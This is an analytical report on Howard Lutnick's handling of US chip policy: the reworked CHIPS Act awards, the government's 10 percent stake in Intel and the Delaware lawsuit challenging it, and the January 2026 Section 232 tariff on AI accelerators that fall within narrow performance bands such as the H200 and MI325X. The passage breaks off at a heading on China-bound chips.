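# Howard Lutnick's semiconductor tariffs, Intel stake and CHIPS Act renegotiation

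## What Lutnick inherited and how he reworked the CHIPS Act awards

Howard Lutnick, who previously ran the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, became US Commerce Secretary in February 2025. His department holds most of Washington's powers over the chip industry. One of its agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the subsidy programs of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds chip factories and research. Another, the Bureau of Industry and Security, licenses exports of advanced chips. The department also investigates imports under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict them on national security grounds. Lutnick has used these powers to renegotiate subsidies the Biden administration had awarded, take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for the government, and recommend tariffs on imported chips. The Senate Banking Committee is looking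 into the diversion of Nvidia chips to China and will question Lutnick under oath behind closed doors on 17 December 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (2026).

Section 232 gives the executive branch unusual freedom over tariffs, because the president can impose a duty without a vote in Congress once Commerce has investigated a category of imports and reported to him. Commerce sent President Trump its finding on chips on 22 December 2025 without publishing it, and a first duty followed within a month, according to the law firm Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026). In *Remarks as Prepared* for a Senate subcommittee, Lutnick (2026) listed steel, aluminum, copper, pharmaceuticals and cars among the other goods to which his department was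 applying Section 232.

The United States designs the most advanced chips but mostly does not make them, and both the subsidies and the tariffs are responses to that. Nvidia and AMD design AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, but own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. For accelerators, that foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Chip companies once did everything in-house but split up as the work grew more complex, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The US share of world chip capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2022, by which time the country produced no leading-edge logic chips (the most advanced processors) at commercial scale. A new factory costs billions of dollars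 and takes two to five years to start working, and Asian governments have supported theirs for decades, so a company with orders to fill has good reason to stay with existing plants.

### How an award works

Congress put $39 billion into factory incentives and $11 billion into research. To get factory money, a company submitted a proposal and, if Commerce liked it, signed nonbinding preliminary terms. Officials then examined its finances, customers and building plans before both sides signed a CHIPS award, the final funding agreement. The company pays for construction itself and claims reimbursement as it reaches milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of output. It can miss a milestone's expected date without penalty, but it forfeits the payment if it misses the later due date. If it fails to finish the whole project by a final "clawback"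 date, it may have to return what it has received. In July 2025, 40 projects had awards, with 161 milestones between them, the last in October 2033.

Commerce tried to set each grant just high enough to make the factory worth building, after counting state aid and federal tax relief. It told applicants to expect 5 to 15 percent of a project's capital cost. GAO found that awards ranged from 4.6 to 38.8 percent, with a median of 14.2. For 27 of the 40 projects, Commerce also negotiated a share of any profits above a threshold, though it set the thresholds so high that it did not expect to collect. The profit-sharing terms were meant to discourage companies from understating their profit forecasts to get bigger grants.

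The tax credit is simpler than the grants and, for most projects, worth more. The 2022 law gave any eligible company that built a qualifying chip plant a credit of 25 percent of its investment. In July 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35 percent for plants that begin construction by the end of 2026. At that rate, a $10 billion plant whose whole cost qualifies would receive a $3.5 billion credit, compared with $1.4 billion from a grant at the median rate.

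By the end of January 2025, the Biden administration had signed awards with 19 companies, worth up to $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Lutnick inherited these contracts before most of the money had been paid out.

### Too generous, or already agreed?

Lutnick told the Senate Appropriations Committee on 4 June 2025 that "a 10% funding just seemed overly generous," the trade publication Construction Dive reported. He wanted grants of "4% or less" of a project's value. He pointed to TSMC, which had kept its $6.6 billion grant while adding $100 billion to its planned US investment. "We're getting more value for the same dollars," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump admin renegotiating Chips Act contracts*. Some awards might not survive. Axios' *Lutnick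 confirms CHIPS Act deals are up for renegotiation* (2025) quotes him as saying that the only deals not getting done were those that "should have never been done in the first place."

The idea behind this is sensible. If a company would build in America for less public money, any subsidy beyond that amount is a gift to its shareholders. The government also had strong bargaining power because it had not yet paid.

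Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat from Oregon, whose state expects $1.86 billion for an Intel site, answered Lutnick at the same hearing. He argued that reopening finished contracts could slow projects and unsettle the companies, and that past some point the delay would outweigh the gain from better terms. In December, after Commerce ended a research award, House Science Committee Democrats (2025) asked whether anyone had weighed the damage to NIST's reputation before breaking a signed agreement. Companies that expect the next administration to reopen their contracts will put less trust in this one's promises.

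Defenders of the original awards also object that the extra investment is a pledge, not an obligation. Companies must meet milestones to receive award money, but they lose none of it if they fall short of a headline figure in a press release. They word such figures accordingly, so TSMC "intends" to expand and Micron "plans" to invest.

When Commerce set the grants, it compared each one with the cost of the factories it supported. Lutnick's 4 percent compares the grant with everything the company says it will spend in America. A company can therefore meet his target by announcing another factory ten years from now, without changing anything about the ones the grant supports.

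### What changed for TSMC, Micron and Samsung

The reworking began with President Trump, who told Congress on 4 March 2025 that the CHIPS Act was "a horrible, horrible thing" and that tariffs would bring factories home more effectively. On 31 March he signed an order creating the US Investment Accelerator, an office inside Commerce that helps investors with projects above $1 billion. The order, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Establishing the United States Investment Accelerator*, put the CHIPS Program Office under the accelerator, with instructions to focus on "negotiating much better deals than those of the previous administration".

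Lutnick then used payments as a bargaining tool, telling the June hearing that his department was "planning to distribute money only if we get much more building in America." It is hard to establish how much he held back from the factories. By July 2025 Commerce had paid out $6 billion and approved 18 of 35 payment requests, with the rest under review. By April 2026 the total had reached $13.1 billion, according to GAO's second review, *Semiconductors* (2026). But $5.7 billion of the increase went to Intel under its new equity deal, leaving roughly $1.4 billion for every other company over about nine months. Much of that slow pace may reflect construction schedules. Excluding Intel's, GAO counted 125 milestones still in progress. Most had not reached their expected dates, nine had passed them, and none had reached its due date.

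The public results for the largest recipients after Intel look like this:

| Company | Grant | Earlier pledge | Grant as share | New pledge | Grant as share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $6.6bn | $65bn | 10.1% | $165bn | 4.0% |
| Micron | $6.2bn, then $6.4bn | about $50bn through 2030 | 12.3% | about $200bn | 3.2% |
| Samsung | $4.7bn | $37bn | 12.8% | none announced | 12.8% |

TSMC's grant did not change, but its pledge has since grown again. Lutnick put the pledge at $265 billion in April 2026, which would bring the grant down to about 2.5 percent of it. Samsung has neither raised its pledge nor given up any of its grant. To reach 4 percent, it would have to raise the pledge to almost $119 billion or give up more than two-thirds of the grant. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no award that Commerce had publicly cut or rescinded, and only TSMC and Micron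 had announced larger investment totals.

For Micron, a memory chip maker, the grant's share of investment depends heavily on which spending total is used. The "before" figure of 12.3 percent comes from Micron's *Manufacturing Expansion*, which compared the grant with about $50 billion of spending through 2030. The $200 billion announced in June 2025 covers a longer program, and most of it was not new. AFP's *Chip-maker Micron expands US investment to $200 bn backed by Trump* (2025) put the addition to Micron's earlier commitments at $30 billion. The comparable earlier pledge was therefore about $170 billion, so the grant's share was already 3.6 percent before the renegotiation and then fell to 3.2 percent. The new total also includes $50 billion for research, according to Micron (2025). If only the $150 billion for manufacturing is counted, the share is 4.3 percent, slightly over Lutnick's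 threshold.

Micron also received more public money. NIST's *President Trump Secures $200B Investment from Micron Technology for Memory Chip Manufacturing* described the extra $275 million as accompanying the expanded investment. But the Biden administration had already agreed preliminary terms for that sum, for the same factory in Manassas, Virginia, in December 2024, as Harris (2024) announced in *Statement from Vice President Kamala Harris on CHIPS and Science Act Investments*.

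Even a real fall in the ratio would not show that the new terms caused the investment. The grant's share would fall from 10.1 to 4.0 percent whether TSMC added its $100 billion because Lutnick demanded it or because its customers wanted more AI chips. Nobody outside the company knows what TSMC would have built under the old contract. The timing doesn't favor the renegotiation, since TSMC announced its expansion in early March 2025, weeks before the Investment Accelerator existed. A TSMC executive later credited AI demand for the faster schedule in Arizona, and Micron's own announcement mentioned "anticipated AI-driven demand". The threat of tariffs may well have counted too, but that would be a success for the administration's trade policy rather than for the rewritten grants.

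The ratio also leaves out the tax credit, which rose from 25 to 35 percent as the ratio fell. If all of TSMC's original $65 billion had qualified at the old rate, the grant and credit together would have covered about 35 cents of each dollar. At the new rate, on $165 billion, they would cover about 39 cents. Both figures are upper limits, because some spending won't qualify and plants that start after 2026 get no credit under current law. But public support per dollar of qualifying investment has probably gone up. Congress, not Lutnick, raised the credit, and the increase arguably gives him a better argument than the one he used in June 2025. Commerce had sized the grants on the assumption of a 25 percent credit, so its own method would have produced smaller grants at 35 percent.

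Commerce has changed more contracts than the public announcements suggest. GAO found that it amended awards to 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. Many of the changes were minor. Nine companies got new workforce program terms that, among other changes, dropped requirements to provide childcare. Commerce also removed profit-sharing clauses from two projects. That was an odd concession for a department that wants taxpayers to earn a return, although it had never expected those clauses to bring in money.

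In one amendment, a company that GAO does not name delayed two projects by two years in exchange for adding a third elsewhere that would open sooner. The description fits Micron, which added a second factory in Idaho and later delayed its first one in New York from 2028 to 2030. The award figures also fit, since the $6.165 billion that once supported three factories in Idaho and New York now supports four, with $1.2 billion assigned to the new Idaho plant. If the company is Micron, the government got an additional factory for the same grant but New York's first factory was delayed, so Lutnick and Merkley could each cite the amendment.

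### Natcast and the research money

Lutnick went much further with the research budget. The largest research award, $7.4 billion, belonged to Natcast, a nonprofit the Biden administration had chosen to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Congress had ordered Commerce to create this center, where companies and universities would share expensive equipment and test new designs. Natcast had signed up 200 members and awarded $825 million for a facility in New York to work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on chips. In August 2025 Commerce told Natcast that its agreement was void. Natcast laid off its whole staff the next month.

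Commerce cited the Government Corporation Control Act, which bars an agency from setting up a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically allows it. Justice Department lawyers concluded that Commerce had in effect established Natcast by recruiting the committee that picked its board, and that the CHIPS Act did not allow it to. Their office had earlier advised that Natcast was lawful, but said it had since found errors in its reasoning.

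That argument can't explain the other cancellations. In December 2025 Commerce ended a $285 million award to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a nonprofit whose SMART USA institute worked on virtual models of chip production lines. This award prompted the House Democrats' letter. Officials told GAO that the award did not match the administration's priorities, and Commerce did not claim that it was unlawful.

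Three $100 million awards for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory chips into a working AI accelerator, fared little better. In the clearest case of Commerce withholding payment for finished work, one recipient got $11.3 million for milestones it completed through April 2025, then kept reaching milestones until February 2026, received nothing for them, and stopped work. Commerce terminated a second award before paying anything, and the third company had received no money either.

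Commerce canceled $7.8 billion of research awards, out of the $11 billion that Congress had provided, and by GAO's count had spent only about 5 percent of the total. According to GAO, the change at the technology center took $64.1 million in closing costs and at least two years of planning. GAO mainly criticized Commerce for ending the old arrangements without a detailed plan for doing what the law still requires. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations. In April 2026 it issued a charter under which it will run the center itself, but a month later it had not yet contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to take part.

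### Shares in smaller companies

With the research money free again, Commerce began using it more like an investment fund. In September 2025 it invited new proposals and warned applicants that they might have to give the government shares, warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price), royalties or patent licenses in return. By July 2026 it had signed three awards of this kind: $500 million for SandboxAQ, which uses AI to search for new chip materials; $250 million for I-Pulse, for chips that work in harsh environments; and $150 million for xLight, for a new light source for lithography.

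Larger batches of awards followed as letters of intent. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced $2.013 billion for nine quantum computing companies, half of it for IBM. On 29 July the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters with seven companies, which would share $874 million for research on AI hardware and other advanced computing. GlobalFoundries, which was already due to receive $375 million from the quantum batch, would get up to $300 million to place optical connections beside AI processors. Kepler would get up to $245 million for a new type of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for advanced packaging. The other four, Extropic, Thintronics, OBSIDIA and Aeluma, would each receive between $30 million and $75 million. In both batches the government takes a non-controlling minority stake in every company. The July awards were not final when Commerce announced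 them, and it still had to examine each company before committing the money.

Commerce has also taken equity through the factory program. USA Rare Earth, which plans to mine rare earths and make magnets, gave Commerce $277 million in shares in exchange for a grant of the same amount, so the grant was in effect a stock purchase. The company also gave warrants in exchange for a $1.3 billion loan. Two other materials companies, Crucible Metals and Vulcan Elements, gave equity too, and one earlier award winner, which GAO does not name, agreed to give a warrant.

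By mid-July 2026, CHIPS money had bought equity or warrants in eight signed deals, including Intel's, and there were sixteen letters of intent by the end of the month. The administration had made about 30 such deals across all agencies and industries, according to *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay by a former assistant secretary of defense.

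The case for equity is stronger here than it was for the big factories. If a start-up succeeds with public research money, it can become worth many times the grant, but an ordinary grant gives the public none of that gain. The former official accepts that government stakes can be useful in industries important to defense. The objection is that Congress has clearly authorized only a handful of bodies, such as the International Development Finance Corporation, to buy shares, and that earlier administrations used the CHIPS Act for grants and loans. The essay calls the new reading of the Act "potentially illegal" and criticizes the administration for disclosing so little about how it structures the deals. GAO also left the terms of several stakes out of its published review because they were proprietary.

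## The government's stake in Intel: terms, results and the lawsuit

The first and largest of these equity deals was with Intel, which had won the most CHIPS Act money under Biden. Intel needed cash. It had turned down the chance to make the iPhone's processor, missed most of the AI boom and lost $19 billion in 2024. Its new foundry business was struggling to win major customers, Fortune (2025) reported. Under the award it signed in November 2024, Intel could earn up to $7.8 billion for plants in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Its chief financial officer told investors the next month that the award was "an ironclad agreement." By March 2025 Intel had received about $2.2 billion, and the Trump administration had put the rest on hold, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

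### August 2025

On 5 August, Republican Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman to ask about the stakes that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, reportedly held in Chinese chip companies. He also asked about Cadence, a firm Tan used to run, which had recently pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. On 7 August, President Trump publicly called Tan "highly conflicted" and demanded his resignation (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump accuses Intel CEO of being ‘highly conflicted,’ demands resignation*). "There is no other solution to this problem," Trump wrote, without explaining what the conflicts were (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Trump Urges Intel CEO to Step Down, Calling Him ‘Conflicted’*).

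Tan met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House on 11 August. Trump later said he had told Tan that the United States should be given 10 percent of Intel, and that Tan replied, "I would consider that." On another occasion Trump said Tan had arrived "wanting to keep his job" and "ended up giving us $10 billion." Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, quoted both remarks from press reports in the lawsuit he brought the following March (Paisner, 2026, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*).

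In the public version of that complaint, long passages about what Intel's directors knew were blacked out. Much of that material became public in November 2026, and WIRED was the first to report on it. It includes Intel's notes of a phone call, a summary written for the directors, and board minutes.

About a week after the Oval Office meeting, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, made Intel a verbal offer. The government would release $8.9 billion in awards Intel had already won and take roughly a tenth of the company's stock in return. On a follow-up call, he told the chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation," according to notes quoted by Stan (2026) in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. He said Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said "rejection will have consequences"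 he could not predict. He also suggested the directors consider the value of having the administration on Intel's side, including with customers.

The board met on 14, 20 and 22 August. On 20 August, according to the minutes, the directors thought the economic terms were "not, in their current form, attractive to the company." They approved the deal on Friday, 22 August, and Intel announced it that afternoon. Lutnick soon released a video in which Tan welcomed the government's investment, and Intel staff joked that Tan looked like a hostage, TechSpot reported.

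These papers give only Intel's record of what Shapiro said, and Commerce did not answer WIRED's questions. But Intel's people wrote them before anyone had sued, so they are much better evidence than the complaint. They show a demand with a deadline and a vague threat, but they don't prove everything Paisner alleges. He argues that Trump and Tan had effectively settled the matter on 11 August and that the board's three meetings were "mere window dressing." Trump's boasts support that reading, yet in one of the remarks Paisner quotes, Tan promised only to think about it. Paisner's claim that the directors feared Trump would attack them next is an inference from what had happened to Tan.

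### What the government got, and what it gave up

The government agreed to buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion, according to Intel's announcement. Of this, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of Intel's CHIPS award, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for defense and intelligence agencies in a protected facility. The announcement's "total investment of $11.1 billion" also includes $2.2 billion that Intel had already received as an ordinary grant, for which the government got no extra shares.

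The two sides apparently started with the amount of money and the percentage, then calculated the share price from them. The unpaid awards came to $8.869 billion in the contract, and dividing that by the number of shares gives $20.47. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion, or roughly $25 each, which means the government paid about a fifth less than the market price. The 9.9 percent is a share of the stock that existed in June 2025, and counting the new shares, the government owned about 9 percent.

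In exchange, Commerce gave up most of its control over how Intel used the money. The contract discharged Intel's obligations under the CHIPS award as far as the law allowed, and removed the clawback and profit-sharing terms from the $2.2 billion already paid. Only the Secure Enclave money still depends on Intel doing the work that program requires. These terms are hard to reconcile with Lutnick's earlier position that the government should pay only in return for more construction. A month before the deal, Intel had announced that it was slowing construction in Ohio, and under the old contract Commerce could have withheld payment until the work was done. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, a critique from the left, faults the administration for dropping the old contract's milestones.

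The government also has very little say as an owner. It gets no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote its shares as the board recommends, with limited exceptions. The LPE Project objects that taxpayers became Intel's largest shareholder while promising to stay silent. But for anyone worried about politicians running a chip company, the voting requirement is one of the deal's better features.

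The last piece is a warrant that lets Commerce buy another 240.5 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, at $20 each. Commerce can use it only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 percent before late August 2030. The warrant is meant to discourage Intel from selling the factories. At the late November 2026 share price of $57.40, the government would gain about $9 billion at the other shareholders' expense if Intel gave up control. The warrant would not deter a sale if the stock fell below $20.

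### Was Intel already owed the money?

That August, Lutnick told CNBC that Biden had planned to "just give away" the money and that Trump was getting shares for the public in return, according to a news report reprinted by the Connecticut Debate Association. The argument has force because, with a plain grant, taxpayers help pay for Intel's recovery and its shareholders keep the gains. Shares give the public part of them without adding debt to a company that was losing billions. Lutnick also said in a video on X that Tan had told him he did not want the grant money as a handout. CTech noted that neither man explained why. Supporters cited security too, arguing that Asian governments were backing their own chipmakers and that, by Tan's account, Intel was the only company doing both research and manufacturing for leading-edge logic chips in the United States.

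Paisner argues that Intel's directors gave away stock for money the company "already had earned or had a right to receive," so that in substance the government only promised to do what it had already promised. A party to a contract can't usually demand extra payment for doing what it agreed to do. His best evidence is Trump's post of 25 August 2025, which said "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL."

Lutnick and Paisner both assume that Intel would have received the $8.9 billion anyway. If so, taxpayers got the shares for nothing, and Intel's shareholders gave them up for nothing. If Intel might never have collected the money, then it received something valuable for its stock, and the government paid for the shares.

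Intel's accounts suggest that it was already owed part of the money. By late June 2025 it had met the requirements for $850 million that Commerce had not yet paid. It could collect the other $4.8 billion or so only by doing more work, some of it years away. The deal turned all of that into cash with no milestones attached. This helped Intel, which was short of money, but part of the benefit came from removing a risk that Commerce itself had created by holding up payments, and that part is hard to call generous.

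In their motion to dismiss the lawsuit, Intel's lawyers argue that the directors negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants, rather than simply giving in. The words "in their current form" in the minutes fit that account, as does Paisner's own complaint, which accuses the directors of "negotiating for the Voting Agreement." But the main terms hardly changed. Shapiro asked for about a tenth of Intel in return for $8.9 billion in existing awards, and the government got that.

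Other critics care less about Intel's shareholders than about what the deal did to the subsidy. ITIF's *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) pointed out that Congress created the grants to cover the extra cost of building chip factories in the United States, and argued that taking equity would dilute that purpose. If a company must give up a dollar of stock for every dollar of grant, an American factory still costs more than an Asian one, and the grant becomes a share sale, which in Intel's case was at a discount. On this view, the main subsidy left for Intel's new plants is the tax credit.

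In a letter to Commerce published by the Senate Banking Committee, critics in the Senate questioned the conversion and called some of Trump's remarks about the deal "fantastical." Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to political ownership itself. He argues that a powerful government shareholder gives managers a reason to please politicians when they should be making commercial decisions.

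The voting clause doesn't fully answer that objection, because the government can influence Intel without a shareholder vote. Shapiro's remark about customers is one example. In another, Tan called Lutnick in August 2026 before Intel announced a sale of new stock, and Lutnick approved, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Chief executives often consult big investors, and there is no sign that Lutnick asked for anything. But the contract describes the government as a passive investor, and unlike most passive investors, it can tax Intel's imports and license its exports.

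### How much have taxpayers made?

The stake has been very profitable on paper but volatile. Intel's stock had its worst day since 1974 in late October 2026. The table shows the value of all 433.3 million shares and compares it with two things the government might have done instead. The June share price is calculated from the value of the stake, and the August price from the 375 percent return that Semafor reported.

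| Date | Share price | Value of stake | Gain over a grant with no shares | Gain over paying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, deal price | $20.47 | $8.9bn | $8.9bn | $0 |
| June 2026, peak | about $141 | about $61bn | about $61bn | about $52bn |
| August 2026 | about $97 | about $42bn | about $42bn | about $33bn |
| 27 November 2026 | $57.40 | $24.9bn | $24.9bn | $16.0bn |

Lutnick counts the whole $24.9 billion as gain because he compares the deal with a grant that gave the government no shares, in which case the money would have left the Treasury anyway. An ordinary investor would subtract the purchase price, leaving a gain of $16 billion. Subtracting the earlier $2.2 billion as well, which Intel included in the cost in its announcement, leaves $13.8 billion.

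Lutnick's comparison is right for the $850 million that Intel had already earned. But any part of the $8.9 billion that Intel would never have earned, because it missed its milestones, has to be subtracted, since the government would have kept that money. The true figure is probably between $16 billion and $25 billion, and nearer the top if Intel would have finished most of the work. That range excludes the value of the construction commitments that Commerce gave up, which nobody has estimated.

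These gains are unrealized. Between June and late November, the stake's value fell by about $36 billion, four times what the government paid for it. Selling so many shares could also lower the price.

The rise in Intel's share price also doesn't show that the government rescued the company, because private investors were interested before the deal. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had committed $2 billion by the time Lutnick confirmed on 19 August that he wanted 10 percent, according to AP News' *Trump administration vying to own a big stake in Intel* (2025). Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion the next month. Intel's stock sale of August 2026 started at $15 billion and grew to $20 billion, more than twice the government's purchase, to pay for AI projects including the delayed Ohio factory. The government did not take part, so its percentage shrank. Washington's backing may have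 reassured these investors, or they may have invested anyway as demand for AI chips grew. The share price doesn't show which, and it is a poor guide to whether Intel's factories can win customers and make good chips, which is what the CHIPS money was for.

The profit has no bearing on whether the purchase was lawful either. If anything, it means more is at stake in Paisner's case, because any gain the government makes on shares it should not have received comes at the expense of Intel's other owners.

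### The lawsuit

Paisner asked to inspect Intel's records in November 2025. The company refused at first, then gave him some board papers under a confidentiality agreement. On 5 March 2026 he sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specializes in corporate disputes. His case is mainly a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. A shareholder normally has to ask the board to sue first. Paisner says that would have been futile because most of the directors had approved the deal.

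Paisner makes four claims. He says the directors breached their duties to Intel by approving the deal without considering alternatives or establishing that it was legal, and that they wasted company assets. He says the contract is void because no law allows the government to buy the shares, and that the voting agreement weakened every other shareholder's vote while protecting the directors' own seats. He also alleges that Intel's law firm, Skadden, had a conflict of interest because it had promised $100 million of free legal work to causes backed by the administration, including work for Commerce.

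The government moved the case to federal court on 10 April under a law that lets federal agencies and officials take lawsuits out of state courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The case is now before Judge Richard G. Andrews. The docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) shows that on 21 May Intel and its directors asked him to dismiss it, as did Lutnick and Commerce. A hearing is set for 10 December.

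Paisner's most far-reaching claim is that the CHIPS Act prohibits the government from taking shares in Intel. He points out that the Act provides for grants and loan guarantees to encourage investment in factories and equipment but never mentions taking shares. He argues that this omission rules out the deal because only Congress can make the government part-owner of a public company. The Justice Department replies that the Act expressly allows the arrangement. Intel, however, warned investors in a securities filing that a court or another branch of government might find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable."

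The administration read the Act much more strictly that same month, when it voided the Natcast agreement. The two positions can be reconciled, because the administration objected that Commerce had created a corporation in Natcast, and buying a minority stake in Intel did not create one. But Commerce had just canceled its largest research award for lack of authority, so it had good reason to explain exactly where its authority to buy stock came from. Laura Taylor-Kale, the former defense official who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations essay, welcomes the suit because Congress has not pressed that question itself.

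The newly public papers help Paisner less against the directors than they might seem to, because a more convincing government threat makes the directors' decision easier to defend. Delaware courts usually defer to directors who make an informed decision without a personal stake in it. If the government really was prepared to keep withholding the grants and make trouble with customers, a careful board might have concluded that giving up a tenth of the company would do less harm. Paisner responds that the directors were protecting themselves and never properly considered refusing or suing for the money.

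At this stage Judge Andrews has to take the facts in the complaint as true and decide whether they would support a legal claim. He could dismiss the case on the ground that Paisner should have gone to the board first. The stake would then stand without a ruling on whether the CHIPS Act allows it. If he lets the case go on, Paisner could demand more documents and question the people involved, possibly including Shapiro. If Paisner eventually wins only against the directors, they could owe Intel damages while the government keeps its shares.

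If he wins on the CHIPS Act, the court could cancel the shares and the warrant. His complaint does not offer to return the $8.9 billion, because he maintains that the money already belonged to Intel. The government would presumably want either the money back or the old milestones restored, and Intel could again be bound by a construction schedule it has abandoned. The decision would also threaten the seven other signed deals in which Commerce has used CHIPS money to get shares or warrants.

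## The chip tariffs: what is taxed, what is exempt and what broader duties would do

Lutnick is also trying to bring chip factories to the United States by taxing chips made elsewhere. So far the duties imposed have been much smaller than those threatened. Commerce opened its Section 232 investigation of chips on 1 April 2025. In August, with the investigation still under way, Trump proposed a 100 percent duty and suggested that companies with American factories, or plans for them, would not have to pay. A duty of that size could have raised the cost of AI servers by as much as 75 percent, according to *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In January 2026 Trump signed a 25 percent duty on a few AI accelerators, with exemptions for most American uses.

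### Lutnick's findings and his two-phase plan

The only public account of Lutnick's December 2025 report is the summary in Proclamation 11002, which Trump signed on 14 January and the Federal Register published as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Lutnick found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about a tenth of what it needs. Because chips are essential to weapons and to all 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure, he concluded that an interruption to imports could weaken industry and the military.

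His finding on AI chips was more qualified. He decided that importing them threatens national security when it does not contribute to "the buildout of the United States technology supply chain." The same accelerator can therefore be considered harmless if it is bound for a data center in Texas but a threat if it is bound for somewhere else.

Lutnick recommended two phases of action. In the first, the government would keep negotiating with other countries and put a 25 percent duty on "a very narrow category" of chips. In the second, after the talks ended, it would impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with a tariff offset that lowered duties for companies investing in US chip production. Trump adopted the first phase and said only that he "may consider" the second.

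### Which chips pay the 25 percent

The first-phase tariff applies to goods in three customs categories for computers and their parts. To owe the duty, a product must contain a logic chip that falls inside one of two bands, each with a range for computing power and a range for memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory:

- total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
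- total processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100, with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

Total processing performance is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The legal formula also has a factor of two because it counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as a single step. Manufacturers' datasheets already count them as two operations, so multiplying the datasheet figure by the bit length gives the same result. The rule uses the "dense" figure, which is half the figure Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

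Nvidia rates the H200 at 1,979 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits. Multiplying by 8 gives 15,832, and the chip's memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it falls inside the first band. The same calculation for other accelerators, using their makers' published specifications, gives these results:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 8 bits | Total processing performance | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Inside a band? |
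|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes, the first |
| AMD MI300X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 5,300 | No |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes, the second |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The H100 has the same computing power as the H200, but the tariff doesn't cover it because its memory is slower. The B200 isn't covered either, because it is too powerful. Officials evidently drew the bands around two particular products, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* names the H200 and MI325X as examples of what the tariff covers.

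Even these chips are exempt if they are for:

- US data centers
- repairs or replacements in the United States
- research and development in the United States
- startups
- consumer electronics outside data centers, including gaming and cars
- civil industrial uses outside data centers, such as factory robots
- the public sector

Lutnick can add other uses if he decides that they strengthen the US technology supply chain or domestic manufacturing.

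The data-center exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data. Traditional data centers need only 5 to 10 megawatts, according to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*. A hospital group that put H200s in its own small facility would have to qualify some other way, perhaps through research, or pay the duty. The government's instructions also did not specify what evidence importers needed to prove what a chip was for, according to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case.

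### Why AI servers come in almost untaxed

The chips in a server full of B200s are outside both tariff bands, so the importer declares that and owes nothing under the chip tariff, whether the server is going to a large AI data center or an office. The server doesn't need the data-center exemption, though press accounts usually credit it. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, gives the exemption as the reason that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no duty paid.

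The exemption makes a difference only for H200s and MI325Xs going into large American data centers. No public data break down the $143.2 billion by chip, but Blackwell had replaced the H200's generation as Nvidia's main product before the tariff began, so the bands alone probably leave most of that value untaxed. If Trump ended only the data-center exemption, most AI servers would still come in duty-free. To tax them, he would have to widen the bands or impose a new duty.

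The chip tariff also exempts chips from other tariffs. In November 2026 the US Trade Representative left semiconductors out of new duties on countries it accuses of overproduction, because Section 232 already covers them. Yet it had named chips among South Korea's main overproducing industries, as 안 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times.

### A tariff on chips bound for China

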